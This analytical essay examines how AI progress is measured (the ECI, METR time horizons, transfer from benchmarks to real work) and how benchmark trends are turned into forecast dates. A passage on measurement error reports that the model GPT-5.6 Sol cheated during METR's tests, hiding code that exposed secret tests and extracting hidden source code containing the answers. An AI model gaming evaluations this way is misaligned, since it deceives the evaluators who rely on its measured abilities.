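The ECI doesn't remove the distortion, because its intervals depend on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data just as well, so the scores can't be used to tell which curve is right. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% is the same gain as going from 50% to 88%. On the straight line, it is only about a quarter as much, since it covers 10 percentage points rather than 38.

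Lewis thinks the choice between these curves matters little for the overall picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a shifted or stretched version of the same curve. Without that assumption, the data still determine the order of the models but not the gaps between them. Even a perfect interval scale for answering benchmark questions would not be an interval scale for the abilities people care about.

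Time horizons have this problem too. Two hours is twice one hour, but a model with twice the time horizon need not be twice as capable. Lewis illustrates this with Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the 426 minutes added by this one upgrade would represent more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

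He admits that this pair is a favorable example for his case. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its gain on the 80% horizon was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But Opus 4.5 gained more than all earlier progress on both horizons, and any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in each doubling than it had gained in total before.

A logarithmic scale removes this absurdity, because the step from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 between one minute and 293. Lewis also favors logarithms because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, and a less able person takes some multiple of a more able person's time. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at maintenance tasks from METR's codebase, though few people would call them ten times as capable. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in time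 horizons is compatible with steady growth in ability.

The ECI fits this view. Ho and colleagues found that it predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), using the formula

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year. The straight line on Epoch AI's chart and the upward curve on METR's therefore show much the same progress, and the curve by itself is not evidence that a takeoff has begun.

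The logarithm of the horizon isn't a true interval scale either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

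Lewis's objection defeats claims about how many times more capable AI has become, and it weakens claims about acceleration. It matters less for questions about task length in hours. Someone who asks when AI will complete month-long programming tasks needs only good measurements of long tasks, not a scale of general capability.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the ECI scores of the best models, and the fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. The best score rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, found that progress had sped up by about 90%. The obvious candidate for the cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which companies began releasing later in 2024.

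The method raises many false alarms, though. Ho and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which capability rose at a constant rate, and it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38), which would raise the probability of an acceleration from 50% to 72%. The figure of 1.95 from the real data also fell just short of their threshold of 2.

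The case for a real acceleration therefore depends heavily on other measures. Lewis reports that Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in three of them. It found one in time horizons and in a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. METR's original study had already suggested a speed-up, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported it. METR's January 2026 update made the finding much firmer. Among models released since 2024, horizons doubled about every three and a half months, compared with every seven months in the original trend.

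Lewis offers a rival explanation. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are what such models do best. As these benchmarks became a larger share of the ECI, they may have tilted its single scale towards those skills. Reasoning models would then appear to pull away from their predecessors even if AI in general was improving no faster than before.

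He found some support for this in Epoch AI's data. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without regularisation, which pulls the fitted values towards zero.

METR's task set similarly combines different kinds of tasks. The shortest quarter are mostly single actions that take a person up to a minute or so, while most of the others come from HCAST, a set of longer tasks with many steps. Small gains in reliability raise success rates much more on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and an AI's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of completing all 20 rises from 36% to 54%. Steady improvement would therefore look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. In METR's data, the trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks.

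A single curve does not seem to fit both short and long tasks. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Epoch AI's other checks are also compatible with this explanation. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly flat slope, so it has no join between older and newer tests, and it shows no bend. The mathematics group includes one older benchmark with a flatter slope than the others, and the group's bend looks smaller to Lewis than the ECI's.

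Lewis himself calls the evidence far from conclusive. The ECI's formula adjusts for a benchmark's slope, so steeper benchmarks do not automatically create a false acceleration. A rise from 50% to 88% counts as two units on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but only 1.3 units on one with a slope of 1.5. The correction fails only if the estimated slopes are wrong or if the new benchmarks test a different mix of skills.

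A rough calculation shows how much of the acceleration wrong slopes could explain. Suppose the new benchmarks are twice as steep as the old ones, but regularisation lowers the ECI's estimate of that ratio to 1.5. Gains on the new benchmarks would look a third too large. Correcting for this would reduce the acceleration from 1.95 to about 1.5, which is still substantial.

A change in the mix of skills could explain more, or less, and Lewis has no estimate of its size. In the nearest test, run for another purpose, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results developers advertise with benchmarks that developers ignore. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and is not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but all the benchmarks dated from 2024 or later, so the comparison could not detect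 a difference between the old mix and the new one.

The fast pace since 2024 is better established than the claim that it is twice the earlier pace. By March 2025 the best model in METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, well past the short tasks and past the stretch where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. Horizons then grew about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. Neither problem can account for that growth, but they do put in doubt the slow pace before 2024, and therefore the size of the acceleration.

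A single bend between two straight lines also shows only a one-time change in speed, such as a new training method might cause, not that progress keeps accelerating. The same caution applies to newer comparisons of this kind. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers this speed-up undeniable only once unreleased models are included.

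### How precise the measurements are

A researcher who helped create the time horizon has listed its weaknesses in a note for METR. One is its margin of error, which has usually been about a factor of two in each direction and is wider for recent models. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

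According to AIGazine, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, and Lewis uses a figure of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. The intervals for the two models overlap widely, so nobody knows how large the jump between them was. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate figures, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

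The main reason for the wide margins is a shortage of long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original set had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which the best models' horizons passed through during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the range from two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. One or two successes there could have changed the result considerably. Developers could also raise their models' horizons, deliberately or not, by training on similar problems, since descriptions of the tasks are public.

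METR expanded the set in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already described the new version as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. If METR's testers were, as a group, faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

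An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to about five months of progress. That is a serious problem for measuring exactly what a model can do today, but a small one for a forecast spanning several years.

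An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope. If METR has the right times for one-hour tasks but overestimates the times for ten-hour tasks by a factor of two, a model that seemed to improve tenfold would really have improved fivefold, and an apparent doubling time of four months would be 5.7 months. METR acknowledges that it has only estimates of human times for most of its longer tasks, and that a systematic error in these could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that more capable people tended to attempt the harder tasks.

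Cheating by the AI systems has become another source of error, and in one case it overwhelmed the measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some tasks Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

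| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on the scoring rule. With a doubling time of four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

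The 11.3-hour figure is the best guide to what Sol was shown to do without cheating. It may underestimate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That was a reasonable judgement about Sol, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

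METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming.

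The update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. Longer tasks are the obvious way to extend a scale that stops being reliable at 16 hours, but they also create another point where old and new tests have to be linked. Lewis had predicted that extending the scale would be very difficult, because the people who supply the times for new tasks may differ in ability from those who supplied the old ones. If the slope of the trend changes again where the new tasks begin, METR will have to rule out the tasks themselves as the cause.

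## Whether success on benchmark tasks carries over to real work

Even a perfect measure of how well AI does benchmark tasks would not show how well it does jobs. Benchmark tasks differ from paid work, and most of the differences make them easier for AI.

### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

In a note for METR on the time horizon's weaknesses, one researcher points out that the tasks used to measure it are isolated and well defined. Someone who has spent five years at a company knows why an odd piece of code is there and whom to ask about it. Benchmark designers can't assume such knowledge, so they choose tasks that don't need it. When they take tasks from real projects, they often have to remove the context. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI notes that people wrote the original bug reports and fixes for each other, often over long discussions, so a task's description and tests don't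 always match without that context.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks designed to resemble paid work more closely: the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval (OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations). In all three, the AI system receives one prompt, works alone and submits one set of results. An employee would ask what the client meant, show a draft and revise it. APEX-Agents does give the system folders full of duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients, but its designers added this clutter deliberately, and Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic it is.

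Automatic grading also biases benchmarks towards the kind of work that models have practised most, because AI companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a computer can grade. The METR researcher concludes that to avoid overestimating real performance, benchmark designers have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, which is hard.

### How reliable an AI system has to be

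The usual time horizon is set at 50% success, which is too low for many jobs. In the earlier 20-step task, 95% reliability per step gave only a 36% chance of success (0.95^20), because a single mistake ruins the result. To go from completing half of such tasks to completing 98% of them, an AI system must raise its reliability per step from 96.6% to 99.9%, which means making about 34 times fewer mistakes. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never repairs them. If a system with 95% reliability notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its chance of success rises from 36% to 60%.

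How much reliability a job requires depends on how easily someone can check the result. Say a task takes a person T hours, checking the AI's attempt takes c hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and the person does the whole task after a failure. The expected human time is

c + (1 − p)T

If a person has to redo the task whenever the system fails, using the system saves time on average only when checking its output takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task. For a ten-hour task and a 50% success rate, a one-hour check brings the average total down to six hours, but a six-hour check raises it to eleven. The same success rate can therefore save or waste time, depending on how long checking takes.

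The METR researcher thinks that some tasks, where errors do serious harm and are hard to spot, need a success rate of at least 98% before automation is worthwhile. Existing benchmarks can't measure success rates that high. He estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, whereas OpenAI found faults in about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro. He also warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

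### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR (2026) checked how well the automatic grading in SWE-bench Verified predicts whether a project would accept the code. Four maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them, so METR rescaled the results to count 68% approval as a perfect score.

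Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 issues, and their scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points lower on average. Some rejections were about style, but in others the change broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The gap was about as large when METR counted as accepted every change that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain it.

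The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers disregarded the lack of new tests, although they would normally ask for them.

For forecasting, it matters whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Even a constant gap means that AI will reach a given level of useful work later than the benchmark implies, but if the gap is growing, the benchmark also exaggerates the pace of progress. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but the evidence for a growing gap is weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

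### Whether AI saves developers time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and AI use was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a model could score respectably on that benchmark and still slow experts down.

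Other trials from that period and earlier found gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did the same task, and those with AI were about 21% faster, although the margin of error was large. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found that an early code-completion tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26% across three company experiments with 4,867 developers in total. Less experienced developers gained more. The results plausibly differ because METR's developers already knew their projects well and the AI lacked that background. But the trials also used different tools and measures, so the reason is uncertain.

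METR repeated its trial starting in August 2025, and the result was more favourable to AI but much harder to interpret. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

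Both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

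A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Developers hold back a quarter of their tasks from the trial, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. If AI halves the time for the tasks held back and saves 10% on the rest, the trial will find a saving of 10%, although the real saving across all tasks is 20%.

Asking developers how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but the answers are not very informative. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent said that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown in a different group. METR's staff, who know about that slowdown, gave the lowest estimates of any group. If people report a benefit whether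 or not AI saves them time, their reports provide almost no evidence that it does.

### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The increase in output after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, depends heavily on how output is measured.

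| What developers produced | Increase, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A benchmark of programming tasks mostly measures the kind of work in the upper rows. The steps towards a release also require people to review code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), the output Y of the later stage is

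Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the earlier stage and H is human effort. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 while H stays the same, Y rises by 24%. If AI makes X infinite, Y rises by only 26%. Almost all of the possible gain has already arrived, and the next improvement has to come from the human stage.

The number of releases may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The researchers can't tell whether the apps are poor or users haven't found them. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

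*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied such a company from the inside. In June 2025, its technology chief told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase was due to AI. A comparison of each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, gave an increase of 46%. Two stricter methods gave initial estimates of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

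The extra pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so they were not just the old work cut into smaller pieces. But the number each reviewer had to handle doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that obvious errors did not become more common but shows little about how easy the code will be to maintain. The study also does not measure the value of the added code. Kwa (2026) similarly argues that eight times as much merged code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research, although he still infers that researchers' output more than doubled.

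### Freelance projects and other kinds of work

Programming is a favourable case, since AI is more advanced there than in most other fields. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 Upwork projects that covers a wider range of work, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's.

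When the benchmark came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best result therefore rose from 6 projects to 38 in less than a year. With so few projects, the margin of error on the 15.8% figure is roughly five percentage points either way.

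Better elicitation accounts for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The latest systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts.

AI looks far more capable on some benchmarks than on others. In February 2026, the best systems matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks, but on only 4% of Remote Labor Index projects. Human experts graded both. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing text and office documents, while Remote Labor Index projects include animations and floor plans, which require a system to operate graphical software and evaluate what appears on screen.

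Time horizons vary between fields for similar reasons. The METR researcher reports that they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes in visual computer use. If that horizon doubled every four months, as it did in software, it would take about two years to reach five hours.

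A time horizon doesn't make sense for some kinds of work, because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index do not fall as human working time rises. AI still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but it can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Similarly, OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, did not predict whether a model would succeed. The METR researcher, who relays the result, says he doesn't know why. Price should be a fair guide to working hours, so the result is puzzling even for software work.

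### Old models and slow adoption

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that field studies are always out of date. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and a year later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. The newest model in the merge study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Demirer and colleagues also found that each generation of tools had a larger effect than the last. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they also added unattended agents.

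People may also be slow to use an ability that already exists. The company that He and colleagues studied gave its engineers AI tools without usage limits but still took ten months to approach its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Companies may have to reorganise before they see the full benefit, as they did with earlier investments in computers. In its account of Demirer and colleagues' study, MIT Sloan emphasises whether AI can ease the later stages of a process rather than speed up just one stage.

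This reply is a good defence of benchmarks as measures of ability. It offers much less support for using them to infer real-world effects, because review and habits delay those effects whatever the cause. It also can't explain the Remote Labor Index results, which don't depend on anyone adopting AI. The graders assess what current systems produce, and the best system fell short on 84% of projects. Poor elicitation may explain some of those failures, but much of the shortfall is due to a lack of ability.

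If outdated models were the main problem, repeating the merge study with 2026 models should show a much smaller gap. Results in the repeated developer trial moved in that direction, from 19% slower to 18% faster among the original developers, but the margins of error were wide and the sample of tasks was biased.

### Which benchmarks predict real work best

Human judgement of the finished work has the best evidence behind it of any feature that might help a score carry over. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 24 points when maintainers judged the work instead of automatic tests. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to grade in place of humans and adjusted it to match human graders on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for the human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared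 with 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects included a good-looking picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the 3D model it was supposed to show. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice that. The AI judge still ranked the systems almost correctly, so automatic grading is adequate for comparing systems but not for estimating how much work they can do.

How much AI helps probably also depends on the codebase. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, a benchmark of small, new projects is a doubtful guide to work on a system that a company has maintained for many years.

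Tasks from real, paid projects are a more reliable guide to real work than invented ones, because experts who write tasks for a benchmark may make them unusual. APEX-Agents, for instance, used language models to help make its tasks harder. But benchmarks also select among real projects. The Remote Labor Index leaves out any work that involves talking to the client, which is a large part of many jobs.

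A score is also more useful when reported with the success rate on repeated attempts and the time people need to check the results, since these determine whether handing the work to an AI saves anything. Success on long tasks is a good sign of capability in software, where longer tasks tend to be harder, but not across remote work in general.

Brand and Burnham compare three benchmarks, none of which lets the system ask a question or respond to a client's comments. They expect that even near-perfect scores on all three would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

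## From benchmark trends to dates

To turn a benchmark trend into a date, a forecaster needs the present level, the rate of progress, the shape of the curve and the threshold that stands for the milestone. If time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the calculation is

date = starting date + D × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

where D is the doubling time. Benchmark results supply the present level and the recent rate. They provide some evidence about the shape of the curve and none about the threshold, which forecasters have to choose by judgement.

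### Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, and 125 work years are about 14 doublings away. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Four months is a common estimate between the two.

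| Threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| One work year | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| 125 work years | August 2029 | November 2030 | October 2033 |

The threshold affects the date most. Raising it from a month to 125 years delays the date by 2.6 years at the fastest rate and by 5.7 years at the slowest. Switching from the fastest rate to the slowest delays it by about one year if the threshold is a month, but by four years if it is 125 years, because an error in the doubling time applies to every remaining doubling.

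An error in the present level matters less because it only shifts the whole trend, as a uniform error in METR's human times would. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a blog post by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, even the high end would bring the dates forward by only ten months. If AI's horizon on messy real work stayed at a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, the dates would slip by 13 months. So someone who trusts the trend can accept a lot of criticism of the scores and still expect the milestone within a few years.

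The table also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Then n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

and the horizon reaches 125 work years in September 2028, two years earlier than in the table. By June 2029 it is infinite. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the date is November 2035. For a threshold of one work month, the two curves give dates only four months apart.

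A year of data would hardly distinguish the accelerating curve from the slowing one. After 12 months, the first gives a time horizon of about 125 hours and the second about 81. That difference is smaller than METR's usual margin of error, and both figures are far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

### How the AI Futures Model uses time horizons

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses time horizons to forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

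The model uses effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A forecaster relates past time horizons to effective compute, extends that relation to longer horizons, and chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need. This gives the effective compute required. The model then projects when a leading company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and hiring and for the help AI gives to AI research. The model has 33 parameters, so thousands of variations are possible. Only some of the parameter values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

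One of the model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR researcher Thomas Kwa warns in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, found a smaller effect with his own settings in December 2025. When he made all doublings equally difficult, his predicted date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also set the doubling time to four months, it moved back to 2030.

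Kokotajlo prefers an accelerating curve on theoretical grounds. He expects AI eventually to outperform people at coding tasks of any length, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate can't reach that point because it always stays finite. This argument shows at most that the curve must bend upwards eventually. A bend would affect the forecast only if it came before the automated coder, and the argument does not show that it would. Kokotajlo also did not treat the faster growth since 2024 as good evidence of a bend. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including some on which nobody has a theoretical reason to expect acceleration, and companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning at about that time.

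He was also unsure whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. Cotra gives a reason why a low threshold might be enough. People can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging task among several workers, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could plan a large project and assign the pieces to others. Measured horizons might then rise sharply, which is a more concrete reason for an accelerating curve than Kokotajlo's. But Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

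In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. On a simple exponential, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The faster rate shortens each remaining doubling by a month and a half, or 15 months in total if ten remain.

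He lowered the threshold because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This is a legitimate reason, since the model's usefulness is evidence beyond its score. But the score also contributed to the faster trend, and a forecaster who lowers the threshold whenever a model scores well will exaggerate the effect of good scores.

Earlier revisions had little to do with benchmark scores. With its parameters at their median values, the *AI 2027* model had put the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. About 0.6 of those five years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Most of the rest came from slower projected growth in computing power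 and staff, and from accounting for the computing needed for experiments.

### Using uplift instead of time horizons

Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the shape of the curve. His own 8-parameter model starts from uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do something with AI than without it. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, and does them much faster than people, human researchers can spend all their time on the rest. This multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%.

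The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute E:

f = σ(v(log E − log E₅₀))

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises after that. Software efficiency S, which is one of the two factors in E, improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing help, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes.

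Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. He also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so that effective compute was growing 13-fold. Raising automation from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67. With values in the middle of these ranges and constant growth, a rough calculation puts 99% automation in late 2031. A factor of 4.5 moves that date to around the start of 2029, and a factor of 67 moves it to mid-2034. Kwa's full simulation, in which growth can speed up or slow down, gives a median date of 2032.

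Kwa believes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. In his simulations, later dates required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. That confidence is hard to justify from the model itself. He spent about 15 hours on it and took the parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around, so it is not surprising that its date resembles theirs. He also says that a test against past data probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

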